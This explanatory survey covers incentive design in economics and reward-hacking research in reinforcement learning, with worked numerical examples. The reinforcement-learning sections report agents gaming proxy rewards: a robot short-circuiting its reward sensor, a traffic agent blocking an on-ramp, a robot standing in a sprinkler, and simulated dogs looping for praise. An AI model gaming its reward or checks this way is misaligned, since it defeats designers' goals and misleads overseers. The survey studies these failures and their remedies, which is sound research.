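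Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can monitor quality better, which makes it safe to pay for quantity. The employer can also split a job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker on strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

### Evaluators with interests of their own

Many employers assess workers using personal judgement as well as measures of output. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying by the piece, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on the supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Judgement can cover tasks that output measures miss, but the evaluator's own opinions, friendships and finances also influence it.

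In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a firm that can check a worker's findings only by comparing them with the manager's opinion. Rewarding agreement encourages the worker to investigate, since an informed worker is more likely to agree with an informed manager, but also to report what the manager probably thinks. Stronger incentives therefore increase effort but reduce honesty, so the firm may prefer weaker ones.

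An example shows how much information this can destroy. A manager and a worker each estimate the value of a project, with independent errors of variance 1. The average of two honest estimates has an error variance of 0.5. But the worker also has a hint of the manager's estimate, which is off by an independent error of variance 1. A worker paid for agreeing with the manager will report a blend, with two-thirds of the weight on the hint and one-third on their own estimate. Averaging that report with the manager's estimate gives an error variance of 0.83, against 1.00 for the manager alone. If each unit of variance removed is worth 1 and the worker's investigation costs 0.3, an honest worker adds 0.20, while a yes man subtracts 0.13, so the firm would do better not to ask him. The result depends on the worker having some idea of the manager's opinion. Without the hint, the worker's own estimate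 would also be their best guess of the manager's, so they would report it honestly.

Favouritism distorts feedback differently, because the supervisor knows who performed well but rewards someone else. Prendergast and Robert Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), assume that supervisors value the power to help subordinates they like. Firms weigh the value supervisors place on this power against the arbitrary rewards and poor job assignments it causes, and may limit supervisors' discretion with bureaucratic rules.

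Suppose a supervisor must promote one of two workers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 in the senior job. A fair supervisor who can see these values promotes someone worth 0.67 on average, while a coin toss gives 0.50. A supervisor who picks a favourite unless the other worker is better by more than 0.5 gets 0.58. If the supervisor's liking is unrelated to ability, stronger favouritism lowers the average towards 0.50 but not below it. Favouritism does worse than a coin toss only if the favourites tend to be the weaker candidates. It can do worse than a simple rule even when the favourites are not weaker. For example, promotion by seniority gives 0.60 if the senior worker is the better one 80% of the time. These figures leave out effort, which favouritism also reduces, because workers who are certain to win or lose the promotion have no reason to work for it.

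An evaluator who pays the bonus may understate a subjective measure of performance in order to pay less, as Baldenius and Glover note. Workers who foresee this won't respond to the promise of a bonus, so the evaluator has to convince them that the evaluation will be honest, and doing so can cost more than the evaluation is worth.

Suppose a worker does acceptable work 80% of the time with effort, which costs the worker 2, and 40% of the time without it. Acceptable work is worth 7, and only the employer can tell whether work is acceptable. Without evaluation, the worker makes no effort and the surplus is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. A bonus of 5 for acceptable work is just enough to make effort worthwhile, because it raises the worker's expected pay by 0.4 × 5 = 2. If everyone could see the quality of the work, the surplus would then be 5.6 − 2 = 3.6. But because only the employer can see it, the employer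 can save 5 by calling acceptable work unacceptable. To remove this incentive, the employer must pay the 5 either way, to the worker if it judges the work acceptable and to an outsider if it doesn't. The payment to the outsider occurs 20% of the time, so it costs 1 on average. Even honest, accurate evaluation therefore leaves a surplus of only 2.6, compared with 2.8 without evaluation.

In *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, Foschi and Santos-Pinto (2021) prove that the employer and worker will both report their opinions truthfully, and the worker will make an effort, only if the employer pays out more than the worker receives in some outcome. The difference goes to neither of them, and it occurs only when the employer calls the work unacceptable and the worker thinks it was acceptable. This is a version of a general result that W. Bentley MacLeod established in 2003.

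The worker's opinion thus acts as a check on the employer's. Suppose that, in the example, the worker agrees with the employer's verdict 90% of the time. The employer can now pay out nothing when both call the work bad, and about 5.56, which benefits nobody, when only the employer does. That amount is just enough to make understating unprofitable. Such disagreements occur in 2% of cases, so the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.11 and the surplus rises to 3.49, well above the 2.8 without evaluation. If the two opinions were unrelated, the loss would return to 1. The result depends on no court or other outsider being able to verify either opinion.

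Firms can also reduce their own incentive to rate workers dishonestly. An employer who commits to a bonus pool of fixed size gains nothing by understating everyone's performance, since the full amount goes to workers regardless. An employer who expects to deal with the same workers for years has a reputation to protect. Baldenius and Glover find that these remedies can interfere with each other, because repeated dealings also give workers the chance to collude over a pool. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, find that better objective measures can make subjective ones more useful by raising the value of the continuing relationship, which gives the firm more to lose if it breaks its word.

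### Withholding feedback and blurring it

If each honest bad evaluation wastes money, an employer can save by giving fewer of them. William Fuchs, in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (2007), studies an employer who privately evaluates the same worker over many periods. He shows that the employer loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until dismissing the worker.

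If the example above runs for two periods, the total surplus is 5.2 with a separate verdict each period and 5.6 with no evaluation. The employer could instead stay silent until the end and impose a single penalty of 25 only if the work was bad both times. A worker who makes an effort in both periods then faces a 4% chance of the penalty, and skipping effort in one period raises it to 12%. Those 8 percentage points add 2 to the expected penalty, which exactly equals the cost of the effort skipped. The expected waste over the two periods is 0.04 × 25 = 1, compared with 2 under separate verdicts, so the surplus rises to 6.2.

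The scheme works only if the employer says nothing after the first period. A worker who was told then that the work had been good would know that the penalty could no longer apply and would stop trying. The scheme also assumes that the worker can bear a loss of 25 and that feedback doesn't teach the worker how to do better. If it did, the worker would lose something by not hearing the first verdict early, and the model leaves that loss out. The comparison is between feedback along the way and feedback at the end, since a worker who is never evaluated makes no effort in either period.

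Giving workers no feedback is also better in some other models. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2022) cites work by Lizzeri and colleagues in which interim evaluation is not optimal even though there is nothing to learn about the worker's ability. In tournaments, where workers compete for a prize, whether interim evaluation is optimal depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises.

In Ostrizek's own model, the employer has a reason to underreport success on purpose. Neither the employer nor the worker knows the worker's ability, and effort achieves more when ability is high. The employer designs the evaluation, and the worker learns about their ability from it. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of good output by 20 percentage points if ability is low and by 60 if it is high. A worker sure of having low ability needs a bonus of 5 to make an effort, and one sure of having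 high ability needs 1.67, for an average of 3.33. A worker who thinks the two equally likely needs only 2.50, so workers cost more to motivate, on average, once they know their ability.

Since pay depends on the evaluation, the employer can't motivate workers without telling them something about their performance. Ostrizek shows that the best compromise in the first of two periods is a "tough" evaluation, which never passes bad work and sometimes fails good work. In the terms used for verifiers, it has false negatives but no false positives. Suppose that able workers produce good output 90% of the time when they try, less able ones do so 40% of the time, and a worker initially thinks they are equally likely to be either. After a bad result, the worker would put the chance of high ability at 14% if the evaluation were accurate, but at 34% if it passed only 70% of good work. After a good result,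 the chance is 69% in both cases. The tough evaluation reduces the average bonus needed in the next period from 2.72 to 2.58, but the current bonus has to rise from 2.50 to 3.57 because good work earns it less often.

The workers in this model know how tough the evaluation is, so they aren't fooled. Toughness is still the best policy with overconfident workers, because it preserves more of the optimism that makes them cheap to motivate. With underconfident workers, the employer either evaluates with full accuracy to correct their pessimism or, if learning is too costly, passes some bad work. In the last period, when there is no later bonus to consider, full accuracy is best for everyone.

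All of these results compare blurred feedback with accurate feedback. They don't show that having no evaluation would be even better, and the model assumes that the employer always wants effort, which requires some evaluation. The results also depend on the worker seeing each period's pay as it arrives. In a 2019 version of the paper, Ostrizek notes that if the employer could record output secretly and credibly promise to pay what is owed at the end, fully accurate and fully delayed evaluation would be best.

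### Exploiting a worker who learns by trial and error

The workers so far know the rules and calculate their best response. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) replace them with agents that don't know the principal's strategy and use a learning algorithm to adjust to past payoffs. Lin and Chen study how much a principal can gain from this over many rounds, compared with U*, the most it could earn per round from an agent that always responds optimally to a known strategy.

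The answer depends on what the algorithm guarantees. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round. (If the agent receives signals, the comparison allows one fixed action for each signal.) A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it used the first, for instance by resting whenever it worked moderately.

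An employer can earn more from a worker who always picks the action that would have earned the most so far than from one who responds optimally to the current bonus. Suppose a worker can rest, work moderately at a cost of 1 and succeed 40% of the time, or work hard at a cost of 2 and succeed 60% of the time. Each success is worth 10 to the employer. If the worker responds optimally, the employer makes at most 3 per round, with a bonus of either 2.50 or 5 per success. If the worker instead relies on past earnings, the employer can offer slightly over 5 for 100 rounds, during which the worker works hard, and then stop paying. The worker switches to moderate work, which still has the best record because it would have earned a total of 100 in the first 100 rounds, and continues for another 100 rounds while losing 1 in each. The employer makes 300 in the first half and 400 in the second, or 3.50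 per round.

The worker ends with nothing, the same as if they had rested throughout. Moderate or hard work throughout would have done no better, so the worker has no regret in the usual sense. But resting whenever the algorithm called for moderate work would have saved 100, so the swap regret is large. Lin and Chen prove that a principal can do significantly better than U* against some no-regret agents of this type, called mean-based because they favour actions with good past averages. Their proof uses a case in which the principal controls what information the agent sees.

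Against an agent with no swap regret, the principal's advantage disappears. If the agent's average swap regret is δ, the principal can't exceed U* by more than a multiple of δ, even if it knows the agent's algorithm and changes its strategy every round. It may fall short of U* by much more, up to a multiple of √δ. This is because an agent with an average loss of δ might, with probability √δ, choose an action worse for itself by √δ, and that choice can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. The upper limit requires that the agent have no private information. Earlier work found that a principal can sometimes exploit a no-swap-regret agent that has private information.

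Lin and Chen don't compare their agents with agents that get no feedback, but the definition of regret includes such a comparison. A no-regret agent can't do noticeably worse on average than any fixed action, including the one it would have taken without feedback. This guarantee applies only to the payoffs the agent learns from. An agent that settles on B because of the incomplete log has no regret when measured by its recorded rewards, even though its true success rate is lower than it would be without feedback.

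## Optimising a proxy reward: results from reinforcement learning theory

Reinforcement learning theorists have worked out how general the problem with the incomplete log is and what a designer would have to know to rule it out. They usually work with a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each state, or each action in a state, has a reward.

### Errors about which the designer knows nothing

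Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They measure an agent's regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows its environment. They prove that if any true reward function and any pattern of errors are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

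The proof assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pairs each possible world with its opposite. If state s is worth R(s) in one world, it is worth 1 − R(s) in the other, where different errors produce exactly the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in them add up to 1. If the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, staying in the shower earns 1 when the signal is right and 0 when it is inverted. A robot that ignores the signal and tosses a coin to choose between them earns 0.5 on average in either world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, without some assumption about the errors, no agent can outperform a random one.

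Designers usually know something about the errors, so Everitt and colleagues add favourable assumptions. Only a few states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is wrong. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Even then, an ordinary agent can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and only the highest and lowest are wrong, because they have been swapped. The agent explores, settles in the state that shows 1.0, and earns a true reward of 0.1 per step. Choosing a state at random, without looking at any rewards, would earn 0.55 on average. A more careful agent, which treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, can fail just as badly, because the observed reward it comes to favour may be corrupt.

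One remedy is to cross-check a state's reward from other states. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, instead of relying on the sensor that fails in the shower. If the agent can learn each state's reward from a state known to be safe, it can work out the true rewards. It can also do so by majority vote if at most q states are corrupt and it can learn each state's reward from more than 2q different states. In both cases, its regret per step shrinks to zero. The designer has to know which states are safe, or have an upper limit on the number of corrupt ones.

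The other remedy, quantilisation, needs only the upper limit. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. With a threshold of 0.55 in the ten-state example, it picks among five states and earns 0.62 on average, slightly more than random choice does. If a share c of states may be corrupt and the threshold is 1 − √c, the agent earns at least (1 − √c)² per step under the same favourable assumptions. This minimum is 0.94 when one state in a thousand may be corrupt, but only 0.31 when two in ten may be, which is less than random choice earns in the example.

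Everitt and colleagues also ran agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. With one goal tile, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, earned an average true reward of 0.0085. The experiment had no agent without feedback, but under the grid's rules, one that stood still on an empty tile would have earned 0.1. Quantilising agents earned 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2 but only 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, while Q-learning still earned about 0.01.

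### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, however hard the agent optimises. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial cases where it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

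This follows from the fact that expected reward is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the average number of times it takes action a in state s, usually with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a constant slope across the space of points. If the proxy's slope and the true reward's slope point in different directions, some direction leads up the first and down the second. A policy with room around it on all sides can always take a small step in that direction. The step is impossible only if both slopes point the same way, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

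Even a proxy that ranks every action correctly can fail this test. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that picks the first action 55% of the time and the third 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both measures. Switching from this policy to always picking the second action raises the average proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the average true reward to 0.5.

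Considering only policies that come close to maximising the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because policies in either set can still vary in every direction. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies can make a proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. Rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, since cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

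Uniform underreporting passes the test because it doesn't change how policies rank. Almost any other error fails, but failing means only that a harmful switch between policies exists. In the three-action example, an agent that fully optimises the proxy always picks the first action, which is also the best by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Under the definition, a drop in true reward counts even when both policies do better than no feedback. To certify that a proxy is unhackable, the designer would have to know how the true reward ranks all policies, and would then have little need for a proxy.

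### The reference policy as the threshold

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose defining reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

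The first condition reflects how designers choose proxies. Someone who uses average speed to measure traffic flow is thinking of ordinary driving, where higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The condition also excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. The second condition uses the no-feedback baseline as the threshold. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking only if the result is worse than the reference policy, in which case the designer would have done better to leave that policy alone.

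A strong correlation doesn't keep an agent above the threshold. Suppose the reference policy picks among three actions as follows:

| Action | How often the reference policy picks it | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1% | −10 | 2 |

Under the reference policy, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.78 and the average true reward is about 0.49. But the proxy is highest for the third action, so an agent that fully optimises it always picks that action and earns a true reward of −10. The proxy matches the true reward for the other two actions, and the reference policy takes the third so rarely that the correlation stays high despite the error.

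The incomplete log from the opening example also misleads the agent, even though its entries correlate strongly with actual successes, at about 0.75 when the agent picks evenly between A and B.

### Penalising departures from the reference policy

In the three-action example, the agent comes to harm by doing constantly what the reference policy almost never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true improvement that takes account of such shifts. Let π₀ be the reference policy, π the new one, R the true reward, P the proxy, and r their correlation under π₀. Then

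[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)]/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²) )

where J is a policy's average reward per step, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the old one's. An occupancy measure is a policy's visit counts expressed as shares of the total. To calculate χ², divide the new share by the old one for each state and action, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1.

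The proxy can be split into two parts, one that rises and falls with the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. A gain in proxy reward can come from either part. Under the reference policy the error averages zero, and a new policy can raise that average by at most √χ² standard deviations. The formula subtracts the largest gain the error could account for, so any remaining gain must come from an improvement in the true reward.

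For a policy that always picks the first action, χ² is about 1. The bound guarantees an improvement of 0.28, and the actual improvement is 0.51. For a policy that always picks the third action, χ² is 999. The bound allows a loss of up to 13, and the actual loss is about 10.5.

This suggests training the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). In the example λ is about 0.32, and the best policy under the penalty picks the first action 99.5% of the time and the third 0.5%. It earns a true reward of 0.94, nearly double the reference policy's. It also takes the harmful action five times as often as before, because the penalty discourages relying on any rare action without distinguishing the harmful one from the others.

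To set the penalty, the designer has to know r, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Rare disasters make r hard to estimate. A sample of 500 choices from the reference policy in the example would miss the third action about 61% of the time. In that case, the designer would estimate a correlation of exactly 1 and set the penalty to zero. The bound also doesn't apply to a policy that does something the reference policy never does.

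### Results in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five tasks, each with its own reference policy:

- In the traffic task, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true reward depends on journey times and the proxy is average speed. An agent trained on the proxy blocks a motorway's on-ramp, which speeds up the cars already on the motorway and strands the rest.
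- In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In the glucose task, it gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In the language-model task, a smaller preference model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

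The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and scales differ between tasks. The penalised results are for whichever penalty strength worked best.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | KL penalty on action distributions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.93 |
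| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −12.20 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −73.4 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.81 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 6.33 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy in all five tasks, so training on the proxy was worse than no training. With the occupancy penalty, it did better in all five. The penalised agent closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task.

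Language-model training usually penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action distributions, which are the probabilities with which they choose each action in a given state. In the glucose task, the policy trained with this penalty did slightly worse than the reference policy, and in the pandemic task its lead of 0.06 was no bigger than the standard deviation between runs. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence didn't help in either task. Small changes in each action can add up over many steps. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's choices, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty captures this drift because it compares the states that the two policies reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a general guarantee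 like theirs.

For a language model that writes a single response to each prompt, the two approaches are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. KL grows much more slowly than chi-squared as an agent shifts towards rare behaviour. In the three-action example, moving from always picking the first action to always picking the third raises KL from 0.7 to 6.9, but chi-squared from 1 to 999. Chi-squared did somewhat better in the language-model task, although the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

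Choosing the best penalty strength requires measurements of the true reward, which a designer who depends on a proxy may not have. However, the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the action-distribution penalties.

### Goodhart's law and when to stop

Another way to limit the damage is to stop training early. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The corresponding pattern in reinforcement learning is that the true reward rises at first, then falls as the agent keeps optimising the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point through the geometry of visit counts.

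The visit counts that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. An agent that starts in the interior moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a side of the polytope, it has to move along that side to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new side changes the agent's direction again, and later changes are more likely to make the true reward fall.

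With three actions and a single state, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the actions have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, but proxy rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0. An untrained agent picks each action equally often and gets an average true reward of 0.53. As training raises its proxy reward, the agent picks the third action less often, until it reaches the triangle's edge and no longer picks it at all. It then picks the first action 44% of the time and the second 56%, for a true reward of 0.78. From there it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing the first action with the second, so its true reward falls to 0.60, which is still higher than before training. If the second action's true reward were 0.3, the agent's true reward would rise from 0.43 to 0.61 and then fall to 0.30, which is worse than with no feedback.

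Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in simulated gridworlds, trees and randomly generated environments, pairing true rewards with proxies at various angles to them. They found a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. They measured each drop from the peak, so this figure includes cases like the first version of the example, where training still helped. It doesn't show what share of agents ended up worse than their untrained policy.

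The stopping rule requires the designer to set an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions. The agent stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's slope. Up to that point, the true reward cannot have fallen under any reward function within θ of the proxy. An agent that stops on time therefore can't end up worse than the untrained policy it started from.

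In the example, sliding along the edge raises the proxy only 19% as fast as the initial climb, so any θ of 11 degrees or more stops the agent at the edge. The true angle is 34 degrees in the first version and 54 in the second, and true reward peaks at the edge in both. A designer who trusted the proxy too much and set θ at 10 degrees would get the full drop in true reward. If the proxy had been right, however, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.09 of true reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

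A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still be at a large angle to it. In the earlier example with the disastrous third action, the correlation is 0.78, but the angle is about 145 degrees because it gives rare and common actions equal weight. Any claim that the angle was below 90 degrees would have been false, so the stopping rule would have offered no protection. A designer who knows only how the proxy performs on ordinary behaviour knows the correlation but not the angle.

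### Leaving something out

Many proxies accurately measure some things that matter but omit others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several valuable attributes and limits on which combinations are possible. The proxy increases with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. They prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use what this frees up to increase a measured attribute, which would raise the proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who stops taking any care once speed earns a bonus, responds to the same kind of incentive.

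Whether this is worse than no feedback depends on how low the neglected attribute can fall. Suppose an agent can divide up to 10 units of resources between attributes x and y, and the true value is x × y. It starts with 2 units of each, for a value of 4, and the proxy counts only x. If y can't fall below 1, the agent ends with 9 units of x and 1 of y. The value is then 9, so training has helped even though the proxy ignores y. If y can fall to 0.1, the value drops to 0.99. Training does harm if y can fall below about 0.42.

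Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition under which optimising any such incomplete proxy must eventually push true value below a given level, provided the ignored attributes can fall far enough. Skalse and colleagues describe the result as covering environments where each further unit of an attribute adds less value and takes more resources to obtain. To rule out harm, a designer would need to know which attributes the proxy leaves out and how far they can fall.

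### Repairing the proxy

A designer can also use the agent's behaviour to find the proxy's mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, then a person compares examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy and chooses which they prefer. The method uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats the process with the corrected reward.

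Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours small, targeted ones. Where the original proxy's scores match the person's preference, it tries to leave them unchanged. Where they don't, it favours lowering the score of the behaviour the person rejected over raising the score of the other. This suits proxies that score a few actions too highly. In the example with the disastrous third action, an agent trained on the proxy always picks that action, and a person who saw the results would prefer those of the reference policy. Lowering the third action's score from 2 to anything below 1 makes the first action the best under the proxy, and the agent then earns the maximum of 1. The method relaxes its preference for small corrections over time, in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

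Penalising the agent for departing from a reference policy limits how much it can gain if that policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use the reference policy mainly for contrast, so it can be well short of optimal. They report that, on benchmarks including traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, their method matched or beat others that learn from preferences and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

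They also prove that the regret of one variant grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The proof covers tasks with a limited number of states and actions, where the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can already list. It also assumes that the person's choices follow a standard statistical model, in which the more one example's true reward exceeds another's, the more likely the person is to prefer it. The designer doesn't need to know how good the proxy is, but does need someone who can recognise bad behaviour when they see it.

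## Experiments with simulated agents and human trainers

People who recognise bad behaviour can still reward an agent in a pattern that teaches it the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this with simple simulated agents, such as a virtual dog, that learn from a person's praise and criticism. In most of these experiments, the person's responses are the only reward, so the natural no-feedback baseline is an untrained agent or one that moves at random.

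### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

Most trainers praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game also gave mostly praise. The agent's appearance may affect this balance too. In a pilot study of 14 people, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, found 2.65 positive responses for each negative one when a robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plain one, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

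An agent that adds up future rewards can learn the wrong behavior from generous praise. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk to a house without trampling the garden. The yard is a square of nine tiles, with the dog in the bottom left corner and the house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other tiles are garden. The trainer gives 0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each wrong step, and 1 for entering the house, which ends the session. A step from the garden back onto the path counts as correct.

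When the dog is one step from the door, it can go in and earn 1. It can also step down into the garden (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5), which earns a total of 1 and brings it back to the same tile. Each lap adds another 1, so ten laps followed by the house earn 11. A dog that maximises its total reward therefore keeps circling and never goes in. A bigger reward for entering wouldn't help, because the dog could always put off collecting it. A dog that ignored the trainer and wandered at random would reach the house after 18 steps on average, so this feedback is worse than none.

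Agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, circling forever is worth 24.6 to the dog, compared with 1 for going in. At 0.9 circling is worth 2.1, and at 0.7 only 0.35. The dog goes in when γ is below about 0.83. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9.

Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits, and other researchers call them positive reward cycles. To measure their harm, Knox and Stone modeled the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers and trained new agents on each model with different discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score because they failed to get out of the valley within the limit of 400 steps. With γ at 0.99, 18 agents did. The agents trained with γ at 1 performed well at first and then collapsed, yet they collected more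 predicted human reward than agents that considered only the immediate response. The experiment used the latter agents as its baseline and didn't include an untrained agent, but an untrained agent couldn't have scored lower than the agents that collapsed.

The 19 trainers had originally taught a short-sighted agent and might have responded differently to one that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train a robot live in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. The more weight the robot gave to future rewards, the less often it reached the goal. Trainers adapted, and most of those whose robot had a discount factor of 0.99 or above gave more criticism than praise. But 35 of the 42 reward patterns still contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the patterns from people who had mostly criticised.

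### Praise as a comment on the last action

The dog in the example would do well if it judged each step only by the response to that step. Next to the door, it would earn 1 for going in and −0.5 for stepping into the garden, so it would go in. It wouldn't credit the detour with the praise that follows, and it would reach the house in four steps.

TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how the trainer will respond to each action in each situation, then picks the action with the best predicted response. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account.

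People do seem to use praise to comment on an action. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to respond to single steps by virtual dogs in a yard like the one above, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under these responses, a six-step loop through the garden would have given a dog a total reward of 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most also knew that rewards could outweigh punishments, as 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

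In a second experiment, 37 people taught one dog, whose improvement over several simulated days was scripted. The loop still yielded net positive reward for 24 of them, though its average value fell to 0.67, partly because people gave less praise as the dog improved. Neither experiment trained a real learner, so they show that the loops exist but not how much the loops reduce performance.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 180 people taught simulated dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted, and others treated it as a reward to maximise. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The trainers of reward-maximising dogs didn't reduce their praise for intermediate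 steps, even as the dogs exploited it. The task was not too hard for these dogs, because simulated trainers taught every type of learner by giving a high reward for entering the house by the path and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The study compared types of learner and had no untrained dog as a baseline.

Reading praise as a comment doesn't always work. In the 2015 experiment, 17 of the 39 people tended to praise any step that kept the dog on the path, even one away from the house. If the praise is equal in both directions, a dog that treats it as a comment can't tell which way to go. The method also fails when the trainer rewards results rather than actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* (2021) notes that TAMER learns a bad policy from a true reward because it takes no account of what comes later. If a trainer gave a reward only at the house,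 TAMER would have no guidance anywhere else.

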